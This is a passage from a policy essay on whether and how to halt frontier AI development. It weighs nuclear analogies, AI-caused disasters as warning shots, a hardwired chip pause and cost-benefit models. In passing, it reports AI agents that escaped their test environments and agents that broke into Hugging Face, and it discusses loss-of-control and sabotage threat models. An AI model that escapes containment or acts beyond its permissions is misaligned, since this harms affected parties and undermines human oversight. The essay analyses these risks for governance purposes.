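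Other critics reject the comparison for different reasons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it "conceptually flawed" because AI has so many uses, and warns that the comparison will give people false hope of controlling the spread of models. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) similarly argues that policymakers should work on norms for responsible behaviour because tens of companies and countries are developing AI. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* proposes studying how states have tried to control other information technologies. That record is not very encouraging. The United States, for example, restricted exports of strong encryption software for years, then lifted most of the restrictions around 2000, when the software was already available worldwide.

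War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* accepts that nuclear weapons and AI both allow one person to make a decision that affects millions of people. But unlike the American president, the heads of AI companies are not elected. AI companies also make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models, whereas armies lock their nuclear weapons away.

Defenders of the nuclear comparison mostly use it to draw lessons for AI, not to find treaties to copy. Hatz argues that nuclear history can help even where the technologies differ, because finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful. She cites Toby Ord, who argues that because Soviet spies obtained Manhattan Project secrets even from Los Alamos, a leading AI developer cannot count on staying far enough ahead to leave its safety work until the last moment. This lesson applies as long as rivals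 want the developer's secrets, even if AI is otherwise unlike a nuclear weapon.

Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, uses Cold War game theory to compare the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to betray the other. He thinks it may be closer to chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that the game can change if both sides know where the danger begins. Neither would then gain by going past that point, and their main problem would be trusting each other to stop in time.

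The critics are right that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor template for AI. Their objections count less against the idea of a halt, because the treaty was designed to stop more countries from getting a weapon that five already had, while a halt would apply to those already in the lead. LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent, and harder, than creating international frameworks. Starting at home makes sense for the United States at least, because Congress can bind the leading American companies without a treaty. But US law alone would not be enough for a halt, which has to include developers in China.

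The Foreign Affairs article says that AI has not yet had a moment like Hiroshima, when fear turned into political action, and that it would be too dangerous to wait for one. The warning is sound, but Hiroshima is a worse example than the article suggests, because much of the action that followed from that fear was building bombs.

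## What a war or an AI disaster would probably do to AI development

After Hiroshima, governments sped up their work on the bomb. An AI disaster could likewise speed up AI development, so anyone who expects one to cause a halt needs a reason to think governments would respond by stopping. In 2026 a group of researchers who want an immediate halt tried to work out which events would lead governments to stop, and concluded that quite possibly no warning shot will ever lead to an adequate response.

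### Eight criteria for a warning that works

The researchers list eight criteria. The event has to be likely, and it has to happen early enough for people to act on it. It has to be visceral, and also sudden, because people get used to slow changes. It should be unexpected, since an event that everyone predicted gives nobody a reason to reconsider. People must attribute it to AI, whether or not they are right. It must produce a backlash against developing AI, though it could easily produce enthusiasm for more. Finally, a response must be available, with well-placed people arguing for it.

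A pandemic that somebody started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but people would struggle to attribute it to AI. Scientists still disagree about where the 1918 flu and Covid-19 began, and an engineered germ might carry no trace of the software that helped to design it. An AI company might find the attacker's conversations in its records if it had kept them and the attacker had not spread the work over several accounts and models, but the company might not admit what it found. Governments might also be too busy caring for the sick to regulate AI, and doctors might be using AI to look for a cure.

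Military uses of AI are the least likely to provoke a backlash. About 80,000 Americans use the Maven Smart System, which helps the armed forces find targets, but it has spread gradually and largely in secret. Armed robots look frightening on film, but people have got used to each new kind before the next one arrived. If AI wrote software that let one drone beat ten, the generals who noticed would want to buy it.

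The researchers think cyberattacks on power, water or fuel are likely, and that people would readily feel their effects. Such attacks are also easier to attribute to AI, because most serious attackers will soon be using it. But experts have predicted these attacks for years, the public may get used to them, and politicians may call for AI defences, as some senators did after the November outages.

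The criteria are a useful checklist, but history suggests that a warning doesn't have to meet all of them. Radioactive fallout helped to produce the test ban even though it built up in children's teeth over several years rather than suddenly.

### A blackout and a war, judged by the criteria

Suppose that attackers use AI agents to shut down the electricity grid across several American states for a week in January, or that the United States and China go to war. The researchers cover attacks on infrastructure in general but leave war between great powers for later work, so the judgements about war in this table are not theirs.

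| Criterion | Week-long blackout | War between great powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | Plausible; smaller attacks have happened | Less likely in any given year |
| Timely | Perhaps | Doubtful, since governments would be busy fighting |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden | Yes | Probably, after months of tension |
| Unexpected | Only in its scale | Partly |
| Attributed to AI | After weeks or months | Only if AI seemed to start or decide the war |
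| Backlash | Against attackers, power companies and perhaps AI | Mostly against the enemy |
| Response available | Several bills and plans | Little that enemies could agree on |

People would certainly feel the blackout. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security community remember it. In 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to stop pumping fuel to the south-eastern United States, and drivers queued and panicked even though the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. A week without heating would be far worse. When a winter storm cut power to millions of Texans for several days in February 2021, the state counted 246 deaths.

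Finding the cause would take time. After the blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, investigators took three months to publish their first findings. If they suspected an AI-assisted attack on the grid, they would have to show both that somebody had attacked it and that AI had made a difference.

After an AI disaster, people might have several AI developers to blame. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) describes a hacker who stole the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. He allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, and then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them privately, so a halt to training would not stop future attackers from using the ones already released.

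After earlier infrastructure failures, the US government mostly tried to protect the systems that had failed. Two years after the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards for the grid mandatory. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the government issued its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines. The most likely response to an AI-assisted blackout is more protection of this kind, with a large budget for AI defences. A second blackout might build more support for a halt than the first, because people would have seen the AI defences fail.

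Support for a halt would probably be stronger if an AI system had acted by itself, because officials could not blame a criminal. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts even this. A system clumsy enough to cause a disaster that people survive is not the kind the book treats as most dangerous, and companies could blame the disaster on the system's stupidity and propose a smarter one as the remedy.

### Four effects of a major war

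A war would increase the demand for military AI. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, after spending about $2 billion and employing more than 100,000 people. The US Army also paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that American research contracts from the Second World War led to clusters of high-technology industry, so the effect can long outlast the war.

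Ukraine is a more recent example, and few Ukrainians would vote to give up the autonomous drones and ground robots their army now uses. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10-20 per cent to 70-80 per cent. The defence ministry reported that ground robots carried out nearly 24,500 missions in the first quarter of 2026, and the General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 per cent.

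Much of this software is small enough to run on a drone, so demand for it is not the same as demand for frontier AI. War can also divert effort from long-term projects. In 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale atomic bomb programme, partly because they did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. But governments would want the best available models for hacking and intelligence work, and they would fear that the enemy's next model might be decisive. On balance, wartime demand would weigh strongly against a halt.

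War would also destroy trust between governments, making an agreement to halt AI harder to reach. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range weapons, and the Senate never ratified it. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and suspended the treaty the following February. Arms control has sometimes survived such conflicts. Nixon signed the first limits on missiles in Moscow in May 1972, weeks after American bombs had damaged Soviet ships in North Vietnam, and both sides roughly observed SALT II for years without ratifying it. But the two governments weren't fighting each other directly in any of these cases. In a direct war, no army would show enemy inspectors its data centres, because inspections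 would also reveal targets, a concern that hurt the Baruch Plan.

The third effect, damage to chip production, would slow AI regardless of what governments wanted. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which imports nearly all its energy and usually holds less than two weeks' supply of liquefied natural gas. A blockade could therefore stop the factories even if no one attacked them. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that TSMC and ASML could remotely disable the chip-printing machines if China invaded. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output.

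Losing Taiwan's factories would still not halt AI development. Developers would keep the chips they already had, and governments would probably claim many of those chips for the war. Export controls have cut Chinese companies off from most of TSMC's best chips, so American companies depend more on Taiwan. The shortage might therefore narrow the American lead and give Washington another reason to hurry. Once companies had built new factories elsewhere, development could speed up again.

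The fourth effect would come after the war, when governments might build new institutions. The Allies drafted a plan for the United Nations in 1944 and signed its Charter in June 1945, while they were still fighting Japan. The political scientist John Ikenberry argues that the winners of major wars use their temporary strength to create international rules, partly to preserve their advantage. This effect would favour restraint, but it would come late and might restrain only the losers. In November 1945 American troops broke up Japan's cyclotrons, machines for research in nuclear physics, and dumped the ones from Tokyo in the sea. The American government kept its own cyclotrons and went on making nuclear bombs. A war between two nuclear powers might also end with neither able to impose terms, or with little left to govern.

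A great-power war is therefore more likely to slow AI development by destroying factories than by persuading anyone to halt it.

### Stopping AI by force

Some people have proposed using or threatening force to stop AI before it causes a disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case in Time in March 2023, a week after the open letter asking for a six-month pause. He wanted governments to agree to shut down the large computing clusters, track every advanced chip and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, including militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike. He also thought they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

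His premise is that a superhuman AI built with today's methods would kill everyone. If so, even a terrible war would be better, because some people would survive it. He has since stressed that he meant states enforcing a treaty, and that violence by individuals would be wrong and useless. Many treaties depend on a willingness to use force, though nobody may need to use it if everyone believes the threat.

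But few governments are nearly as certain as Yudkowsky about the danger, and the less certain they are, the harder it is to justify risking a nuclear war. They could also bomb the wrong building. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq did not have. Even an accurate strike may only postpone the problem. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Saddam Hussein responded by putting much more money and staff into a secret weapons programme. Airstrikes are also a threat suited to weak countries, and the leading AI developers are in two nuclear powers.

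*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence without a treaty. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to dominate the others with AI would expect them to sabotage its project, first through spying and covert interference, then through cyberattacks on its data centres or power stations, and as a last resort with missiles. They think something like this already exists, because data centres are easy to attack and no great power could safely let a rival get superintelligence first. They want states to make the steps of escalation clear and to build data centres away from cities, so that sabotage does not lead to a general war.

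The main difficulty is knowing when to act. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but rivals may not recognise a dangerous training run, and a better algorithm may leave no sign. A government could strike too late, or attack a project that posed no threat. Sabotage might only delay a project if its developers had hidden copies of the model. Defenders can answer that rivals have managed vague red lines before and could clarify these by talking. That would help, but experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that cooperation fails quickly when nobody knows where the threshold is. A newer danger is that a government that found foreign AI agents in its data centres might reasonably mistake an accident for sabotage. OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

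### How companies and the public might react

Curi reported on 9 October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt. They expected the cause to be a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said that it rehearses a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

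The planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down but would struggle, because many members of Congress know little about AI and stopping the construction of data centres could badly hurt the economy. The preparations consist largely of educating these members, because executives want to influence the laws Congress would turn to after the first catastrophe. This is sound strategy if Kingdon was right about policy windows, but it means the companies most likely to be blamed are also helping to write the response. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, replied that it "shouldn't take a catastrophe" for Washington to regulate these companies (Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'*).

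In March, even before the summer's incidents, several AI chief executives privately feared a public movement to "ban AI" by 2028, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026).

Polls provide limited evidence of how an incident changes opinion. In a June survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 63 per cent of Americans said they would rather ban AI than leave it unregulated. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the two polls, but the questions differ, so comparing the results cannot show how the attack affected opinion.

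In repeated Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and was 50 per cent in 2025. The rise came as ChatGPT spread, without any disaster. Fukushima gives some idea of how much a disaster might add to that concern. In a 47-country poll taken weeks after the accident, 49 per cent of people favoured nuclear power, and 57 per cent said they had favoured it before. An eight-point shift can decide a close vote, but it would not by itself be enough to override a president's veto.

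A shocked public could also demand the wrong rules. PJ Media, a conservative site, warns in an opinion column that politicians would exploit the "resulting hysteria" and set AI back by a decade. The column is partisan, but the worry is reasonable. Germany closed its reactors before its coal plants, and Congress passed the Patriot Act, with its broad surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. If Anyone Builds It notes that some American officials also used those attacks to justify invading Iraq, which had little to do with them, and suggests that prepared politicians could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, though the Iraq invasion is an uncomfortable model for a good law. The risk of panic is a reason to draft the rules beforehand, when people have time to find the mistakes.

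### The hardwired pause

One plan that could be ready is the "hardwired pause", which more than two dozen researchers proposed in a working paper in early October 2026. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) describes it as a way to stop AI by targeting chips. Krueger is one of those researchers and also campaigns for a moratorium.

The plan depends on a difference between training a model and running it. To train a model, chips run it on an example, calculate how each of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) contributed to the error, and adjust the weights. Thousands of chips do this together, constantly exchanging results. Running a finished model (inference) needs only the first step. A manufacturer can therefore make a chip that runs models well but is practically useless for training them. In the strictest version, the weights of one approved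 model are built into the circuit, so nobody can change them.

Governments would stop production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only inference chips. They would register the existing training chips, check that nobody was using them for training, and retire them as replacements arrived. Three of the researchers write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that the pause could last a decade or more. Hospitals and banks could keep using approved models, and scientists could still train models in a few internationally supervised centres.

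The supply chain makes new chips fairly easy to control. ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines ship in 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and their mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. *AI breakout time* points out that officials can trace a $400 million machine much more easily than a $40,000 purchase. The scale of frontier training also makes control easier. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley and another of the researchers, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. He also said all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

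The hardwired pause has an advantage over an agreement that only stops training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan under which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. If both sides keep adding chips during the pause, a side that cheats could overtake the other more quickly each year, even though neither has improved its models. For example, if a secret project needs twelve months to gain a decisive lead and the available computing power doubles every year, a project started a year later would need six months, and one started the year after that would need three. The agreement holds only while the other side has time to respond, and stopping the supply of training chips would make that time shrink more slowly.

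Restricting chips would not stop AI development, because algorithms also improve. Krueger says that governments could locate more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. If there were 20 million chips, the missing 0.1 per cent would be 20,000, which on Fithian's figures would take about two years to train another Astra. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, the same hidden chips could then train another Astra in under four months. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, and matching Astra is easier than surpassing it. But a ten-year pause is still much harder to keep than a two-year one, because hidden chips can do more as algorithms improve.

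Under the plan, people would give up whatever better models might have done for them, and Nvidia would have to replace its main product. The developers of the approved models could become protected monopolists, as the Berkeley researchers admit. The pause would also leave existing models in use, including any that can already help an attacker black out a city.

If a pause after a disaster relied on new chips, its worst weakness would be delay, because engineers usually need years to design a chip and manufacture it in quantity. Until then, the pause would depend on finding existing chips and checking what they were doing, with tools that Fithian says are still under development. Governments would need to start that work before the disaster, when fewer people would support paying for it.

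The plan also needs both the United States and China to agree to a pause, though Krueger is right that it does not require trusting China, in the sense that each side would check on the other. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think the United States could start alone, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. *Agreements Have a Clock* is more pessimistic about acting alone, because a country that restrains only itself is exposed, and domestic rules can even increase the danger worldwide.

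Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who worked on the plan, thinks that political will may be the hardest part but that attacks that crippled critical infrastructure could quickly change what policymakers consider reasonable. A blackout might change the minds of US policymakers, but if they blamed China for it, they would lose the partner they needed for the pause.

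## What evidence would justify a halt before a catastrophe

A blackout might persuade politicians to halt AI development, but it would be poor evidence about whether the next generation of systems could escape human control. Good evidence for a halt could also exist before anything has gone badly wrong. To judge that evidence, people have to weigh a danger they cannot measure against future benefits.

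### The basic comparison

A halt is justified if the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause, is greater than the benefits people give up plus any harm the halt itself does. The reduction matters more than the size of the risk. A five-year halt would achieve nothing if the risk were 10 per cent both before and after it.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, and only the 8.2 billion people now alive are counted, the break-even point is easy to calculate. If 10 million people die during a year's delay whom AI would have saved, the delay has to reduce the risk by 10 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.12 percentage points, to break even. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year. To save 60 million people, AI would therefore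 have to prevent nearly every death in the world that year, and even then the break-even reduction is only about 0.73 points.

The result depends heavily on what one counts:

| Assumption | Break-even if a year's delay costs 10 million lives | Break-even if it costs 60 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The catastrophe kills everyone now alive | 0.12 points | 0.73 points |
| It kills one person in ten | 1.2 points | 7.3 points |
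| It kills everyone, but AI has only a one-in-five chance of saving those lives | 0.02 points | 0.15 points |
| It kills everyone and prevents 130 billion future births | 0.007 points | 0.04 points |

The last row assumes that people would otherwise keep having about 130 million babies a year for a thousand years. Philosophers disagree about whether the loss of people who would never exist should count at all. If it does, even a long delay would do far less harm than extinction, as Bostrom argued in 2003. But a halt that became permanent might also deprive those future people of something very good, so counting them supports a long halt more strongly than a permanent one.

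The larger figure for lives saved may also be too high. New drugs need years of trials, however quickly somebody invents them. Existing models would also stay in use during a halt, so the only lives lost would be those that better models could have saved.

These thresholds are for a one-year halt, and a ten-year halt would have to reduce the risk about ten times as much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and proposes a halt that could last for decades. Removing a 10 per cent risk would save 820 million people on average. That would justify 82 years of delay if each year lost 10 million lives, but only about 13 years if each lost 62 million. Anyone who expects AI to cure nearly everything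 soon would need a higher estimate of the risk, or some concern for future generations, to support a halt of several decades.

The harm a halt would do is the hardest part to estimate. People burned more coal when they gave up nuclear power, and a halt to AI could have side effects just as unwelcome. Bostrom lists many. Work might move to less careful countries or to military projects exempt from the halt. Governments might build a surveillance system to enforce the halt and then keep it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the halt, so that progress afterward would be sudden and more dangerous than if there had been no halt.

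### Waiting for a warning

Many people would rather continue developing AI for now and stop if a warning comes. A simple model shows how confident they would have to be of getting a warning to justify this choice.

Let q be the chance that the danger is real, meaning that continuing would end in catastrophe, and let w be the chance that a usable warning would come first. The catastrophe would cost L, a halt costs C, and the warning event itself does harm H. Halting now costs C whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real. If it is real, people either get their warning and pay C + H, or get none and lose L. Assuming that a halt always works, halting now is better if:

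C < q[(1 − w)L + w(C + H)]

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real, a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as a halt, and a warning event would do as much harm as a halt (L = 100 and C = H = 1). If a usable warning is 50 per cent likely, the expected harm from waiting is 2.55, compared with 1 from halting now. If the warning is 95 per cent likely, the expected harm from waiting is only 0.345. The two options do equal expected harm when the warning is about 82 per cent likely.

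| Chance that the danger is real | Cost of waiting if w = 50% | Cost of waiting if w = 95% | Waiting is better if w is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0% |
| 2% | 1.02 | 0.14 | 51% |
| 5% | 2.55 | 0.345 | 82% |
| 10% | 5.10 | 0.69 | 92% |
| 20% | 10.20 | 1.38 | 97% |

On these numbers, someone who puts the danger at 1 per cent should wait however unlikely a warning is, but someone who puts it at 20 per cent would have to be almost certain of getting a warning to justify waiting.

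The probability w covers four conditions: the event happens before the catastrophe, people trace it to AI, governments respond by halting AI, and enough time is left. If each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, w is only 66 per cent. Researchers who proposed eight criteria for an effective warning were much more pessimistic.

The numbers in this illustration are invented, and its most generous assumption is that halts work. If they work only half the time, now or later, the break-even value of w falls from 82 to about 63 per cent, because people lose less by putting off a remedy that may fail. With the 66 per cent from the previous paragraph, waiting would then be slightly better. The model also leaves out false alarms, partial measures, rivals, and anything people might learn in the meantime that would make a halt shorter or unnecessary. It treats a halt as equally hard now and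 later, which supporters of an early halt deny.

### Reasons to act early

A halt, unlike an extinction, is reversible, because a government can end it whenever it likes. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) draws on the theory of financial options. He argues that when regulators do not know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, they should give up something now to keep the ability to prevent it later.

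Preparing for a halt, by finding out where the chips are and learning how to check what they are doing, would secure that option with less loss than halting now. In the example above, suppose that preparation raised the chance of a usable warning from 50 to 80 per cent. The loss from waiting would fall from 2.55 to 1.08. For a government that is not going to halt now anyway, this preparation is worth up to 1.47, which is more than the loss from a halt. It would also make waiting almost as good as halting now, so someone who accepts the option argument could reasonably decide not to call for an immediate halt.

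Preparation for a halt has hardly begun. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a plan called Last-minute Wake-up, for a world in which leaders act only after substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency and then start monitoring computing power around the world. Officials can already track chip shipments and inspect data centres, but other tools the plan might need, such as hardware that reports a chip's location, had no working prototypes in 2025.

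A second article by Sunstein, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), gives three reasons to take special precautions against worst cases. People sometimes fail to grasp how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And risk, where we know the odds, as in roulette, differs from uncertainty, where we do not. All three reasons fit AI fairly well, though the second fits less well if a halt would bring benefits within a few years, as some people expect. But the principle does not determine how much precaution is enough, since keeping track of chips and stopping all training for thirty years are both precautions against the worst case.

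Liability is the usual alternative to precaution. The law lets people take many risks but makes them pay for the damage, which gives them a reason to be careful. This could work well for the break-ins of summer 2026, which caused losses that a company can repay. It works badly for harms that exceed the company's value. At about $8 million per life, the value implied by the study of Germany's nuclear phase-out, a disaster that killed two million people would create damages of $16 trillion, far more than any AI developer could pay. Owners can lose only the value of the company, so they have too little reason to prevent anything worse, including a disaster that leaves nobody alive to sue.

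MIRI's argument against delaying a pause is more specific to AI. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop a dangerous capability, so people who plan to stop just before that point may overshoot it. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, controlling training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which is much more invasive. Meanwhile, there are more chips to find each year, and governments may start building secret data centres.

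Their draft agreement shows what an early halt would involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. These limits are very strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the maximum number of operations to train R1, which it released in January 2025.

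The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms, the part of the plan that Scher and colleagues like least. If algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without permission. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth.

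Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create powers that a government could abuse. They chose a low limit on computing power because nobody knows how much is dangerous. That makes sense if setting the limit too high would be fatal, but the same uncertainty means that no one could rule out beforehand that it was a thousand times too strict.

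### Reasons to wait

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years against trying to control AI before people know how it fails. He thinks engineers usually learn to make a technology safe by seeing real versions fail, and that rules written earlier are likely to address the wrong problems. In 2023 he suggested relying on liability, with punitive damages that would increase if the AI that caused harm had shown signs of running out of control, such as improving itself or deceiving its owners. Small disasters would then be expensive enough that companies would try to prevent large ones.

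The early rules on recombinant DNA support Hanson to some extent, since the danger they addressed never appeared. But those rules imposed little burden, and the scientists could relax them because they had kept the work small while they studied it. Hanson's approach also depends on people surviving and understanding the first serious failures, and so on w, which he evidently thinks is high.

Bostrom makes a different argument, based on what people would lose by waiting. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill them if they wait too long. He assumes that people have an average of 40 more years to live without superintelligence, and that with it medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old for an average of 1,400 years. If the only choices are to launch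 superintelligence now or never, launching it gives people longer lives on average unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent.

That figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, his formula would give a limit of 33 per cent. At a 96 per cent risk, people would expect an average of 56 years instead of 40, but only because of the 4 per cent chance of 1,400 years. In the other 96 per cent of cases, everyone dies immediately. Most people would refuse such a bet. Bostrom allows for this in his later models, which support more caution.

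The more relevant choice is between launching AI now and later. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, and that launching sooner is better if safety research is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

Bostrom makes the simplifying assumption that everyone has the same one in forty chance of dying each year, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year. The real number is about 62 million. Suppose that launching AI today carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At Bostrom's death rate, somebody alive today gains nothing by waiting, because the chance of dying during the first year cancels the improvement in safety. At the real death rate, the best delay is about ten years, or slightly less because people would be getting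 older. The same argument can therefore support launching today or waiting a decade, depending on the death rate, which is already known.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people now alive, and the preface to an online version warns that other important factors would also matter for an overall verdict. That caveat did not reassure the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who in *Full speed ahead* calls the push to accelerate AI abhorrent under present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, and older people gain most from faster development in Bostrom's model, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

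Nobody can measure these probabilities, which gives people another reason to wait before halting AI. In a survey published in 2025, 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, but these figures were personal judgements. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but calls any such estimate very speculative. If speculation were enough to justify a halt, people could stop almost any technology by imagining a large enough disaster.

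The break-even figures help a little, since people who disagree about whether the risk is 5 or 50 per cent might still agree that a year's halt would reduce it by more than 0.73 percentage points. But estimating the reduction is just as speculative as estimating the risk, because the reduction depends on what researchers would learn during the year and whether everyone had really stopped. It is probably best to ask supporters of a halt to describe the steps that could lead to a catastrophe, as well as give a number. The biologists of 1974 could describe each step by which a harmless bacterium might become a dangerous one, and others could check those steps. Supporters of a halt can now point to AI agents that escaped from their test environments, which is evidence for one step towards losing control, though hardly for all of them.

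### How much risk economic growth is worth

Longer life is only one possible benefit. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones built a model in which AI makes people richer but might kill them all, and they have to choose when to stop using it. In his main example, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year while people use AI, and each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

In Jones's model, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times what they spend in a year, because the annual growth rate from AI is ten times the annual risk of extinction. At the start, a year of life is worth about six times annual spending. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income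 brings the same gain in well-being, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling brings half the gain of the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and have run a risk of about 4 per cent.

Both assumptions about money are common in economics, so the model does not settle how long people should continue developing AI. It does show that once people are comfortable, wealth alone is a weak reason to risk extinction. Bostrom adds that Jones's planner would accept much more risk if AI also made people live longer, because additional years of life do not become less valuable the way additional cars do.

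The model also makes the decision easier than it is. In the model, the risk stays the same every year and ends the moment people stop, safety research does not reduce it, and no rival carries on.

### Rivals who continue

A country that stops alone may gain only a little time. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* puts the delay at a year in its main example, because a follower that makes most of its progress by learning from the leader slows down when the leader stops. A lasting halt therefore needs at least two governments, and many people doubt that it could ever be in the interest of both.

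Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that evidence could justify a halt before a catastrophe. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that its AI escapes control and ruins both countries. Winning without such a disaster is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. If the states are equally matched and luck plays only a small part, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

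By their formulas, each state should pause if the other does, provided that losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A state should pause even if its rival races once losing control would be about 8.9 times as bad. Between those two values, both states prefer a joint pause to a race, but each needs some assurance that the other will keep to it. Below 1.6, both race. When luck plays a larger part, racing helps less, and the two values fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

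A government that expected to lose its whole population should put the figure far above 8.9, and would then pause even if no other government did. No government has paused, which suggests that leaders either do not believe the 15 per cent or do not think losing control would be that bad. If so, the dispute is more about evidence than about the logic of the race, which gives some hope to people who think the evidence is strong.

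But the pause in this model is better than any real one. It has no downside and makes superintelligence perfectly safe, and when both states pause, one of them still wins, so they are choosing between careless and careful development. A halt in which nobody builds the system would give both states less. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, but one of their main examples is President Biden's order on safety tests, which Trump has revoked. Their paper had not been peer-reviewed, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

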